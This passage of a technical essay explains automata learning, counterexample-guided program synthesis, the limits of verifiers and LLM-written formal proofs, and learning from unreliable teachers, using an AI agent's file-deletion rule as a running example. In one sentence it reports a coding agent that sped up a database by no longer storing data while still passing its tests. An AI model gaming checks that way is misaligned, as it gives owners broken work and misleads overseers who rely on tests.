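Four of the 11 membership queries (dc, dd, dcd and ddd) concern histories that begin with a forbidden deletion. If the learner had started with the rule that nothing can undo a violation, it would have needed only the other seven.

Sometimes the judge can supply this information. Many parsers, the programs that check whether an input is well formed, report whether a rejected string could still be extended to a valid one. In *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025) replace the membership queries in L* with questions of this kind. They prove that the new algorithm always asks fewer questions than L* when some rejected strings cannot be extended to valid ones, which is true of most practical formats.

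The learner can also use a description of forbidden behavior written beforehand. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, tested this on models of real systems in which errors are permanent. The largest model of a chip-making machine component had 115 states. Given an exact description of which action sequences cause errors, the learner identified this model after an average of 8,368 actions. Within a limit of a million actions, ordinary L# found only 27 states, and a version that used only the fact that errors are permanent found 73. Reductions this large are unlikely in practice for these machines, because Kruger and colleagues extracted the exact description from the known model and doubt that anyone would have one in advance.

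A wrong description can also prevent the learner from finding the target. Kruger and colleagues took exact descriptions for models of TLS, a common internet security protocol, and redirected four transitions in each. A learner that treated every prohibition in the altered descriptions as correct returned a wrong automaton in 55.6% of runs. Such a learner doesn't ask about histories the description forbids, so the judge can't correct a wrong prohibition.

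### Why membership queries are not enough

The learner could have stopped after the second table, without asking whether its candidate was right, if it had known that the target has at most three states. Automata of that size can express 1,054 different rules over two actions, and only one of them fits all 11 answers. The answers are therefore a teaching set for the confirm-and-delete rule within this class. No method that uses only membership queries can guarantee identifying the rule with fewer answers, since 10 yes/no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 rules.

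Without a limit on the number of states, the same answers leave other rules in the version space. In one such rule, confirmations do add up, but only to two. This rule needs four states and gives the same answers as the owner's rule on all 11 histories, but it allows ccdd, which the owner's rule forbids. An owner who says "each confirmation permits one deletion" could easily mean either rule. Asking more membership queries does not solve the general problem because, according to a lecture from the University of Warsaw, infinitely many automata with different behavior fit any finite set of answers.

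Even a known limit on the number of states helps only when the limit is small. The hidden-string rules need up to 2^n − 1 questions, yet an automaton with n + 2 states can represent any of them. It has one state for each number of correct bits read so far, from 0 to n, and one for all strings that are not prefixes of the hidden string.

The same construction can add an exception to an ordinary rule. For example, a rule could agree with confirm-and-delete on every history except one particular history of 40 actions. An automaton for this rule needs at most 44 states, but a learner with only membership queries would have to ask about all 1.1 trillion histories of that length to rule out such an exception.

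Equivalence queries alone are not efficient either. A learner could propose every automaton in turn and would eventually reach the right one, but there are far too many for this to be practical. *Query learning of derived ω-tree languages in polynomial time* (2018) cites a 1990 proof by Angluin that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn automata from either kind of query alone. With both kinds, the counterexample shows the learner that it has missed a state, and the learner uses membership queries to work out what that state is.

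Automata whose states are all easy to reach are an exception. In *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time*, the learner begins with a random walk, a sequence of randomly chosen actions. If the walk passes through every state of the target, the learner needs no equivalence queries. This doesn't help with a hidden string, because a random walk almost always takes a wrong action before it reaches the accepting state, and after that it can never reach it.

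### Replacing the equivalence query with tests

Real judges can rarely answer an equivalence query, and Fernando and colleagues call answering one "almost always infeasible" in practice. So the learner has to look for counterexamples itself by testing its candidate on individual histories.

A systematically chosen test suite can guarantee that the candidate is right, as long as the target has at most a fixed number of states more than the candidate. To allow for two extra states, a standard suite includes a test for each combination of a known state, a sequence of up to three actions from that state, and a continuation from the table. With three known states, 15 sequences (counting the empty one) and two continuations, that is at most 3 × 15 × 2 = 90 tests. Allowing for each additional state roughly doubles the number. Kruger and colleagues note that these tests account for most of the interaction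 with the system, and that for any finite suite there is a wrong candidate that passes it.

The other approach is Angluin's random sampling, in which the learner would draw histories from some source, such as logs of the agent's past work, and stop each check at the first counterexample. With a permitted error ε of 1% and a failure probability δ of 5%, the first check takes up to 369 histories and the second up to 439, so the two equivalence queries in the run above would become at most 808 membership queries. An automaton with 42 states may need 42 equivalence queries, and the total could then reach about 75,000 membership queries.

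The difference between approximate and exact success can matter a lot here. Suppose only one logged history in 1,000 contains a deletion, and all of these deletions are permitted. The first candidate, "never delete", is then wrong on 0.1% of histories. It has a 69% chance of passing all 369 tests, in which case the learner stops and returns it. This meets the learner's standard, because an error of 0.1% is well below the 1% allowed. But the agent can no longer delete anything, even when the user confirms. A smaller ε would make this less likely but would require proportionally more tests. With ε at 0.01%, the first check alone takes 36,889 tests.

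The remaining error can also be dangerous, with the candidate allowing a deletion that the owner forbids. Suppose the owner's rule has another clause: three confirmations in a row suggest that the user is clicking without reading, so a deletion right after them is a violation. None of the 11 histories in the table contains three confirmations in a row, so L* produces the same three-state candidate as before, which wrongly allows cccd. If such a deletion occurs in one logged history in 1,000, the candidate has a 64% chance of passing the second check of 439 histories. The systematic suite would catch the mistake with at most 90 tests, however rare such deletions are in the logs, because the owner's rule has only two extra states and the suite includes cccd.

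The guarantee from random sampling also applies only to histories from the same source as the tests. If a software update makes the agent ask for three confirmations before every deletion, the learned rule will be wrong about every history that contains a deletion, although it passed its tests and nobody has changed the rule. The agent could cause the same change itself if it starts asking for extra confirmations as a precaution, because it will then create histories of a kind that the logs rarely contained.

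## Building a program from counterexamples

Hardly anyone can confirm that a whole rule is right by inspecting it, but a computer can confirm this for some programs. If an engineer has formally specified what a program must compute, a solver can search for an input on which a candidate program fails, and can sometimes prove that there is none. *Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS) uses such a solver in place of Angluin's judge. The learner proposes a program that fits all the examples so far. If the solver finds an input on which the program fails, the learner adds that input to its examples and proposes another program.

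The formal description is called the *specification*. Jha and Seshia recount that CEGIS originally used a complete reference program as the specification. A partial program, called a sketch, defined the hypothesis class, and the learner had to fill the gaps in the sketch so that both programs computed the same thing.

### Tracing the loop

Lecture slides by Seshia contain a small task that shows how this works. The program should turn off the rightmost unbroken run of 1s in a binary number, so that 10110 becomes 10000 and 11010 becomes 11000. The obvious program goes through the bits one at a time from the right. The engineer wants a faster one without a loop, and writes this sketch:

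1. t1 = x − 1
2. t2 = ? OR ?
3. t3 = ? + 1
4. return ? AND ?

OR gives a 1 wherever at least one of its two numbers has a 1, and AND gives a 1 wherever both do. Each gap can hold x or any earlier result. Line 2 can be filled in three ways, line 3 in three and line 4 in ten, so the hypothesis class has 3 × 3 × 10 = 90 programs. Numbers have five bits, and any carry beyond the fifth bit is dropped.

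The learner starts with one example, 00001 → 00000, which 54 of the programs fit. The loop could then run as follows:

| Round | Candidate | Counterexample | Candidate's output | Correct output | Programs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x − 1 | 01000 | 00111 | 00000 | 24 |
| 2 | x AND (x − 1) | 10110 | 10100 | 10000 | 3 |
| 3 | x AND ((x OR (x − 1)) + 1) | none exists | | | 3 |

The first candidate fits the starting example by accident. The second turns off only the last 1, which is enough when the last run contains a single 1. The third fills the zeros at the end with 1s, then adds 1. The carry clears the whole run and sets the bit to its left, and the final AND removes that bit. For 10110, the steps give 10111, 11000 and 10000. The three programs left at the end differ in how they fill line 4, but they give the same output on all 32 inputs, so the learner can return any of them.

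A verifier could try all 32 inputs here. A program with a 64-bit input has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, so the verifier instead gives a solver the statement "the candidate and the reference program differ on x". The solver either finds such an x or proves that none exists. The method also works when the specification is a logical formula. Aldrich, Le Goues and Padhye (2021) show this for a function that returns the largest item in a list. The solver uses one query to find a list and a wrong output for it, then a modified query to find the right output, which the learner can use as its next example.

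A solver can also propose the candidates, by treating the gaps as unknowns and searching for values that make the program fit every example. *Component-based Synthesis Applied to Bitvector Programs* (Gulwani, Jha and colleagues, 2010) synthesizes loop-free programs from a library of components and a logical specification.

### Asking only where candidates disagree

Often nobody has a complete specification, but a user can say what the output should be for a particular input. *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) describes a method for this situation. The solver looks for two programs that fit all the examples and an input on which they disagree, called a *distinguishing input*. The user gives the correct output for that input, which rules out at least one of the two programs. The learner stops when the solver proves that no such pair exists,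 because all the remaining programs then compute the same function.

For the task above, the learner could start from the same example and compare x − 1 with x AND (x − 1). These programs disagree on 00010, and the user says the output should be 00000. This rules out x − 1 and leaves 24 programs. Some of these still disagree on 00011, where x AND (x − 1) gives 00010. The user again says 00000, which leaves three programs that agree on every input. After the first answer, the learner has no reason to ask about 00100 or 10000, because all 24 programs agree on them.

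The user's answers here are more informative than a yes or no, because a five-bit output can take 32 values. The answers can also come from a program instead of a person. Jha and colleagues applied the method to obfuscated code, which is hard to read but produces the correct output for any input when run.

The stopping rule assumes that the hypothesis class contains the target. Suppose the user wants 11111 to stay unchanged because it marks an error. The two answers above would be the same, and the learner would return a program that turns 11111 into 00000. It would not ask about 11111, because the remaining programs all give the same wrong output for it. Jha and Seshia therefore include a correctness check once only one program is left. This makes sense when the check is possible but takes a lot of work, since the learner needs it only rarely, but if nobody can perform it, the mistake remains.

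### How many examples the learner needs

Jha and Seshia prove (Theorem 6.2) that the hardest program in a finite class needs at least as many examples as the class's teaching dimension. The reason is the same as for membership queries. Learning with distinguishing inputs is a clear example, because the learner stops exactly when its examples form a teaching set.

The teaching dimension can be as high as |C| − 1, where |C| is the number of rules in the class, so a class of a million rules could need 999,999 examples. A useful guarantee therefore has to depend on the structure of the particular class.

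The theorem does not hold for a learner that can stop when a verifier proves its candidate correct, because the proof is evidence in addition to the examples. For instance, the class of rules that allow at most one four-bit string has teaching dimension 16, but a learner that first proposes the rule allowing nothing never needs more than one example.

A well-chosen example can make others unnecessary. In the bit-manipulation task, 10110 → 10000 alone leaves the same three programs as the whole trace. However, Theorem 6.1 shows that finding the smallest sufficient set of examples is NP-hard. Each example rules out a set of wrong programs, and the task is to find the fewest examples whose sets together include every wrong program. This is the minimum set cover problem.

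Jha and Seshia turn any set cover problem into a synthesis problem by creating one wrong program for each element and one example for each set. An example rules out a program exactly when the set contains the element. A method that always found the fewest examples needed to rule out every wrong program would therefore solve set cover. A practical verifier returns whichever counterexample its solver finds first, so the learner may need more rounds.

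### Verifiers that only look for mistakes

The loop in the trace ended with a proof, but many verifiers can only report that they found no counterexample. Jha and Seshia define a different kind of query for each case. A *correctness query* returns either "yes" or a counterexample, so a "yes" proves that the candidate meets the specification. A *counterexample query* may return nothing even when the candidate is wrong. For example, testing x AND (x − 1) only on 00001, 00010, 00100, 01000 and 10000 would find no mistake, although the program is wrong on 15 of the 32 inputs.

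To study how much a limited verifier hinders the learner, Jha and Seshia use infinite classes in which each rule is a set of whole numbers. The learner receives a stream of good examples that eventually includes every number the target rule allows. It can also propose a rule and receive a counterexample, a number that the proposed rule allows and the target forbids. The learner succeeds if it settles on the target after finitely many steps, even if it never knows it has finished.

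One limited verifier returns only counterexamples below a fixed bound B. Real tools work like this when they examine only program runs up to a certain length. Suppose B is 100 and a shop accepts all orders above some minimum. If the true rule is "above 200" and the learner proposes "above 150", the proposal wrongly accepts orders from 151 to 200, but the verifier doesn't check orders that large. It would answer every proposal the same way if the true rule were "above 150", because both rules reject every order below 100. Raising B to 1,000 would make these two rules distinguishable, but not "above 1,500" and "above 2,000".

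Another limited verifier returns only counterexamples smaller than the largest good example so far. This resembles simulating a system for only as long as its longest known correct run, or making small changes to correct runs to look for bugs. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend any whole number of dollars up to a limit, and the owner has approved purchases of $3, $7 and $10. The true limit is $10, but the learner proposes $1,000. The only purchases this wrongly allows are above $10, so the verifier returns nothing. The same happens whatever the true limit is, because a rule that allows too much goes wrong only above the true limit, and no good example is larger than that limit.

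In both examples, the learner could find the rule from the good examples alone, because it would eventually see the smallest order that the shop accepts or the largest purchase that the owner approves. But both verifiers cause a failure if the agent might also have no spending limit. After approvals up to $10, the limit could be $10 or there could be none. More approvals don't show which is true unless something tells the learner that it has seen them all. A learner that never settles on "no limit" fails when there is none, and one that settles on it after finitely many approvals could be wrong, because the largest of those could be the limit.

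With a verifier that lacks these restrictions, the learner can solve the problem with one query. It proposes "no limit", and any counterexample shows that a limit exists. The verifier restricted by past examples never returns a counterexample to this proposal, and the verifier with bound B returns none if the limit is B or more.

Jha and Seshia compare which families of rules a learner can identify with each verifier. A learner with bounded memory keeps its current candidate and a finite amount of other information, but not the whole history. The table compares each verifier with one that can return any counterexample:

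| Counterexamples returned | Unlimited memory | Bounded memory |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest one | equally powerful | equally powerful |
| Only those below B | less powerful | less powerful |
| Only those below the largest good example so far | less powerful | neither is more powerful |

A learner gains no power from a verifier that always returns the smallest counterexample, because the learner can find the smallest one itself. If the verifier returns 50, the learner proposes the rules "only 0", "only 1" and so on to find out which numbers the target forbids. The first forbidden number that its candidate allows is the smallest counterexample. This takes at most about 50 extra queries.

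With unlimited memory, a learner can also imitate either restricted verifier by ignoring the counterexamples that verifier would not have returned. Surprisingly, restricting the verifier can help a learner with bounded memory. A learner that has forgotten its earlier examples can propose larger and larger forbidden numbers until the verifier stops returning them. This reveals roughly how large the largest good example was, and so how far to search for the forgotten examples. A verifier that can return any counterexample gives the learner no such stopping point.

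Jha and Seshia also conclude that neither of the two restricted verifiers is more powerful than the other. Their proof does not establish this, because it uses two families that a learner can identify from good examples alone.

### When several programs meet the specification

Even a perfect verifier checks only what the specification requires. Jha and Seshia define a specification as a set of acceptable programs, which is complete if it contains only one program and partial if it contains several. If the specification is partial, CEGIS may return any program in the set.

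Suppose the engineer in the bit-manipulation task has no reference program and writes two requirements instead. The output must not have a 1 where the input has a 0, and the last 1 in the input must become a 0 in the output. The intended program meets both requirements, but 24 of the 90 programs meet them on every input, and 21 of these compute x AND (x − 1). A learner that proposed programs in the same order as before would stop at x AND (x − 1). The verifier would correctly prove that this program meets the specification, although it gives the wrong output on almost half of all inputs. Checking more inputs against these requirements could not reveal the error, but the example 10110 → 10000 would.

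Many specifications describe only what a program is permitted to do, so a program that does nothing satisfies them. Jha and Seshia note that engineers usually add good examples to rule out such "uninteresting" solutions. The rule "never delete" from the file-deletion example has the same flaw.

### Language models that prove their code correct

Language models have made this problem more pressing, because they can now write both programs and proofs. A proof checker such as Lean or Rocq is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs suits language models especially well, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. A model that makes things up therefore wastes time but does not produce false theorems.

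This loop resembles CEGIS, but its feedback comes from a proof checker. If the checker accepts a proof, the program meets the specification, provided the checker is correct and its assumptions hold. If it rejects the proof, the program may still be right. Testing gives the opposite kind of evidence, since a program that fails a correct test is wrong, while passing proves little.

The value of the accepted proof depends on the specification. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a data compression program with a proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. This property is essential, and testing could not establish it for every input. But a program that copied its input unchanged would also have this property without compressing anything. To rule out copying, a specification would also have to constrain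 the format or size of the output.

The danger is greater when a model is also optimizing another measure, because violating a requirement that the checks omit may be an easy way to improve that measure. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed all its tests. A proof would not have prevented this if the specification had also left out storage.

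Proofs also rely on a model of the software and hardware underneath. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a verified implementation of the compression library zlib by *fuzzing*, or running it on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. This revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the program needs to run but that the proof did not cover.

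One response is to focus human attention on the specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's reference implementation. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves, so people have to trust about one line for every 250 lines of proof. A mistake in those 26,000 lines could still make a valid proof irrelevant to what users need.

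The saving disappears if a model also writes the specification and nobody reviews it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer had a Claude model formalize a software kit and obtained 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run doesn't show that the code is correct, and that the difficult work has moved from proofs to specifications and models. They write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the bit-manipulation example supports it. A model that misinterprets the task as turning off the last 1 could write x AND (x − 1), specify exactly that behavior, and prove that the code meets the specification.

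### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

The largest example so far did not require new specifications for each program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote with the company Theorem for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which run part of a library on generated inputs to check for failures. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers turned the expected results of 239 such tests into formal properties. Claude then proved that each test program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition written into the code that must be true when the program reaches it).

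This is much stronger than passing the original tests. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a negligible fraction. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. Claude also prepared fixes for the bugs.

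The proofs are still bounded, like the verifier that looks only below B. They don't cover inputs of 64 MB or more, or library code that the 239 tests never reach. They also assume a single-threaded program on a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. OpenNET lists problems with threads, dynamically linked code and faulty hardware among the remaining risks.

A larger problem is that a no-crash property leaves out most of what a library is for. If the fuzz test for an image decoder asserts nothing about the result, a version that returned a blank image for every file would meet the specification. The proofs therefore show that the tested code is free of certain serious failures, but not that it decodes images, parses text or compresses data correctly. Reusing existing tests made it possible to cover 123 libraries, but it limited the proofs to what those tests could detect.

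Two other parts of the project used specifications of what a program should compute. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the standard for the format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the behavior of CPython, the standard interpreter. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the rest, roughly 850 programs, were known edge cases. The comparison was useful even after the proof because it tested whether the formal description matched the real CPython.

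Most software has no published standard or second implementation to compare with. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) addresses the remaining errors, where software breaks implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, so proving that a program never crashes would usually not rule them out. The researchers tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best. The model has to judge what the developers intended and, unlike a proof checker, can be unsure or wrong.

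## Learning from a teacher who is unsure or wrong

Angluin's methods assume that the judge, usually called a *teacher* in research on learning automata, answers every membership query correctly. People and language models may not know the answer, or may give a wrong one. A missing answer leaves rules in the version space that a correct answer would have removed, while a wrong answer can remove the target rule.

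### Two deletion rules that fit the same answers

Take the rule about deleting files again. Each confirmation (c) permits one deletion (d), and several confirmations in a row still permit only one. Suppose the owner has only thought about single deletions, and answers "don't know" about every history with two or more. Four of the 11 histories that L* asked about then have no answer, and its second observation table looks like this:

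| History | Nothing more | Then d |
|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | no |
| c | yes | yes |
| d | no | ? |
| cc | yes | yes |
| cd | yes | ? |
| dc | no | ? |
| dd | ? | ? |

The row for cd is missing the answer about cdd. If the answer is no, the row matches the one for the empty history, so the deletion has used up the confirmation, as the owner intends. If the answer is yes, the row matches the one for c, and one confirmation permits all later deletions. These two rules differ on cdd but agree on every history with at most one deletion, since both allow a single deletion exactly when a confirmation comes before it.

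Learners often choose the smallest automaton that fits the answers, but that doesn't decide between the two rules here, because both need three states. The history d is forbidden, so it needs a different state from c and the empty history, which are allowed. Those two also need different states, because a deletion is allowed after c but not at the start.

Six of the 16 ways to fill the four blanks give a closed table, and each table defines a different three-state automaton. Four of these automata forbid d but allow dd. If violations are known to be permanent, the learner can discard those four. The owner's rule and its rival remain, and no question the owner can answer will distinguish them.

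### Filling in the blanks

A teacher may be unable to answer because part of the target is unspecified or unobservable, or because finding the answer takes too much effort. *Learning Minimal Deterministic Automata from Inexperienced Teachers* (Leucker and Neider, 2012) surveys algorithms for this situation. *Learning Finite-State Machines from Inexperienced Teachers* (Grinchtein and Leucker, 2006) presents an early one. The algorithm queries the teacher as L* does, then uses a solver to find an automaton that fits the answers. If the teacher answers everything, the algorithm is as efficient as L*.

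The learner needs the solver because L* merges histories whose rows match, and when rows have blanks, the learner knows only that they could match. For example, the row for cd could match the row for c or the row for the empty history, but those two rows cannot match each other. The learner has to choose, and one choice can restrict others because the same history may appear in several cells, as dd does above. Deciding whether a table with blanks can be filled in to yield an automaton is NP-hard.

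In *Automata Learning with an Incomplete Teacher* (Moeller, Wiener and colleagues, 2023), a solver fills in the blanks. If no filling works, the learner needs another state. It can't determine which history should become that state, so it tries each possibility and keeps a queue of tables. In seminar slides on this method, Laumen (2025) reports that the average learning time rose from 0.12 seconds for automata with five states to 25 minutes for automata with 11, when the queue held about 933 tables.

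*An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026) adapts L# to handle "don't care" answers without a queue. With 200 seconds per task, their program solved 1,805 of 1,900 benchmark tasks, compared with 1,073 for the program of Moeller and colleagues. The guarantee is still much weaker than for L*, which needs at most n equivalence queries for an automaton with n states. Laumen and colleagues prove an exponential upper bound, roughly the number of different rules that automata of that size can express. Their proof uses only the fact that a counterexample eliminates the rule just proposed.

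Blanks also make long counterexamples take more questions to analyze. Binary search can't reliably find the useful part of a counterexample when the answer at the midpoint may be "don't know". Stan and colleagues can therefore only guarantee a limit on the number of questions that grows in proportion to the counterexample's length, rather than its logarithm.

### What counts as a correct result

These learners cannot ask whether a candidate is the target rule, because the teacher's answers don't single one out. They instead use a *validity query* to check whether the candidate agrees with every case that has an answer. Any rule that does is a correct result, so a learner can succeed by concluding that one confirmation permits the agent to delete files forever, as long as no answer contradicts that rule.

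The standard makes sense when any behavior is acceptable in the open cases. Laumen and colleagues give the example of an online store that crashes when a customer adds an item to the cart twice and then removes it. An automaton that accepts exactly the inputs that cause the crash needs 20 states, because it also has to track logins and other behavior unrelated to the bug. If the teacher doesn't care about invalid inputs, the learner can leave most of this out and produce a concise description of the bug.

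A preference for small automata makes much less sense when there is a right answer that the teacher can't give, because it can lead the learner to the wrong rule. In another example from Laumen and colleagues, the teacher accepts strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, rejects strings of odd length, and leaves the rest open. The smallest automaton that fits has two states and accepts every string of even length. If the intended rule was that both counts must be even, this automaton is wrong on every string the teacher left open.

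Stan and colleagues define a *target class*, a set of rules that all count as correct. The teacher answers yes if every rule in the class allows the case, no if every rule forbids it, and "don't know" otherwise. Their *inductive teacher* can also say that if one case is allowed, so is another, provided this holds for every rule in the class.

The purpose is to prove that systems are safe. In one example, two tokens start at opposite ends of a track with an even number of cells, and both move one cell at a time in opposite directions. To prove that they never collide, it is enough to find a set of positions that contains the start, contains no collision, and has no move leading out of it. One such set is all positions with an even number of cells between the tokens. Any other set with these properties would also prove this, so the learner doesn't have to find a particular one. The teacher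 says yes to positions the tokens can reach from the start and no to positions that can lead to a collision. About the others, it can still say that if one position is in the set, so is every position the tokens can reach from it.

Facts like these could also settle the deletion rule. Because d is forbidden, "If dd is allowed, so is d" excludes the four strange automata, and "If cdd is allowed, so is d" excludes the rival. An owner who hadn't thought about cdd might still agree to the second fact, reasoning that the first deletion uses up the confirmation. The formal teacher would already have worked out that cdd is forbidden and answered no to it, but people often don't work out everything that follows from what they believe.

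A simpler approach is to replace every "don't know" with a fixed answer. If the file agent's learner treats "don't know" as no, it forbids cdcd, which both the owner's rule and the rival allow. The resulting automaton also needs a fourth state to remember that a deletion has happened. If the learner treats "don't know" as yes, it allows dd although it forbids d, so the agent could make an unauthorized deletion acceptable by deleting something else.

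Stan and colleagues tested both substitutions on 28 safety problems. The learner solved 23 with the inductive teacher, 17 when the teacher replaced "don't know" with no, and 18 when it replaced "don't know" with yes. Always substituting no commits the learner to finding the smallest set that proves safety, and always substituting yes commits it to finding the largest. There may be no finite automaton that describes either set, even when a simple one describes a set in between. On the 13 problems that every version solved, the learner made an average of 146 membership queries when the teacher substituted yes, compared with 203 with the inductive teacher.

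### Random errors

Now suppose the owner answers every question, but each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 11 answers in the L* run are correct is 31%. If the learner asks each question five times and takes the majority answer, the chance rises to 91%, but the run then takes 55 questions.

A learner can do better than repeating everything. *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, 2017) studies a learner that proposes a whole model, such as a ranking, to a user who either accepts it or points out a mistake. In each round, the feedback is correct with a probability p above 1/2, and otherwise it can be anything, even deliberately misleading.

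They arrange the candidates in a graph and link each candidate to every correction a user could suggest. The main requirement is that a correct suggestion always lies on a shortest path from the proposal to the target. The order of the nine poker categories meets this requirement if the user points out two neighboring categories in the wrong order, because swapping them brings the proposal one step closer to the target. A learner that only made each suggested swap could need 36 swaps. Instead, it can always propose a central candidate, chosen so that any correction rules out at least half of the remaining orders. If the user makes no errors, log₂ N proposals are then enough for N candidates, or 18 for the 362,880 poker orders.

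It matters that the user corrects neighbors. In the earlier example with three circular orders, correcting two neighboring categories always leaves one order, but correcting the top and bottom categories leaves two.

When feedback can be wrong, the learner gives each candidate a weight and lowers it when the feedback counts against the candidate, instead of deleting the candidate. With p = 0.9, each answer makes the candidates that fit it nine times as likely relative to those that don't. One wrong answer therefore sets the target back, but later correct answers make up for it. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner needs on average at most

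(1 − δ) / (1 − H(p)) × log₂ N

proposals, plus terms that grow more slowly with N. Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which measures in bits how uncertain it is whether an answer is correct. If we ignore the factor 1 − δ, the main term for the poker orders is about 20 proposals at p = 0.99, 35 at p = 0.9 and 636 at p = 0.6. At p = 1/2 the bound becomes infinite.

### Persistent errors

All of this depends on errors being independent from one round to the next. An owner who has misunderstood a rule will make the same mistake every time, and a test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time. *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez, 2026) extends the idea to teachers whose answers vary, and defines an error as *persistent* if the wrong answer to a question is more likely than the right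 one.

Taking the majority of repeated answers makes such errors more likely. If a language model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, the majority of five answers is correct 32% of the time, and the majority of 101 answers only about 2% of the time. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini 30 times whether each of a set of binary numbers was divisible by three. For several of the numbers, it was wrong more often than right.

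One way to study persistent errors is to limit their number but let an adversary choose where they occur. On up to ℓ cases, a *limited membership oracle* may answer "don't know" and a *malicious membership oracle* may answer wrongly. Both give the same reply if asked about the same case again. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018) apply this kind of model to questions about a user's preferences in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*.

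With only membership queries, a learner can always distinguish two rules despite ℓ missing answers if the rules differ on more than ℓ cases. If ℓ answers are wrong instead of missing, the rules have to differ on more than 2ℓ cases. If they differ on exactly 2ℓ, the teacher can answer half of these cases according to one rule and half according to the other, and the learner can't tell which half is wrong. A single wrong answer can therefore hide an exception that affects only one case.

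But the two deletion rules differ on infinitely many histories, including cdd, ccdd and cccdd. If the owner answers every question and makes at most one mistake, the learner can ask about these three and choose the rule that matches most of the answers. The correct answer to each question depends on which rule the owner intends, so a single mistake still leaves a correct majority.

Counterexamples also help, because each one reveals the correct answer for its history, whatever the teacher said about it before. Chen and colleagues cite a 1997 proof by Angluin and three co-authors that an algorithm called LearnAnyway can still learn automata when finitely many membership answers are wrong, as long as the answers to equivalence queries are right.

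### Language models as teachers

A language model can answer membership queries about a rule described only in words. In *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024), the model Mixtral-8x7B answered questions about a robot's route over colored tiles. The robot had to avoid lava, reach a charging tile, and dry off before charging if it had touched water. Some prompts left out the rule about drying off. The learner also had two demonstrations of the task.

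Letting the model answer "unsure" improved the results. Without that option, it often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then made up an answer, which gave the automaton features that neither the prompt nor the examples supported. The most reliable learner asked about distinguishing inputs, which here were routes that two small automata classified differently although both fit the answers so far. When the model answered "unsure", the learner asked about another route.

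L* did no better than this learner and often did worse. Many of its questions did little to identify the right small automaton, yet each could still get a wrong answer. L* can't use "unsure" answers, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues converted them to "no". Even that worked better than forcing the model to guess, at least on this one task.

Chen and colleagues designed their algorithm, CAPAL, for persistent errors. To decide whether two histories lead to the same state, it compares the answers for many continuations and never relies on a single answer. If the histories lead to the same state, the two answers for a continuation differ only when exactly one of them is wrong. With independent errors at rate η, this happens for a fraction 2η(1 − η) of the continuations, or 18% when η is 10%. CAPAL treats the histories as different only if their answers differ clearly more often than that. Equivalence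 queries then provide counterexamples, which override the model's answers.

For the experiments, Chen and colleagues collected 200 automata with 2 to 50 states, each with a short description in English, and used GPT-4o as the teacher. The table shows how often the model's answers were wrong and what share of the automata each algorithm learned exactly:

| How the model answered | Wrong answers | L* | LearnAnyway | CAPAL |
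|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 15.6% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 25.0% |
| After step-by-step reasoning | 6.8% | 39.3% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| With reasoning and a second check | 4.4% | 42.9% | 71.4% | 67.9% |
| With reasoning and contrasting examples | 4.7% | 53.6% | 71.4% | 82.1% |
| By writing a program to answer | 1.3% | 67.8% | 78.6% | 92.8% |

L* is very sensitive to errors. It failed on about a third of the automata even when only 1.3% of the answers were wrong. The comparison between CAPAL and LearnAnyway is less certain. All the success rates are multiples of 1/28, so they appear to come from 28 automata, not 200. If so, CAPAL leads LearnAnyway by at most four automata, and in one row it is behind by one.

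Having the model write a program worked best and needed the fewest calls to the model, one per automaton. With step-by-step reasoning, CAPAL needed about 31 calls and LearnAnyway about 53. But if the model misreads the description, the program will answer every question according to the wrong rule. For example, a program that lets one confirmation permit all later deletions gives the same answers as an owner who wants that rule. Because these answers are consistent with one another, comparing continuations cannot expose the mistake.

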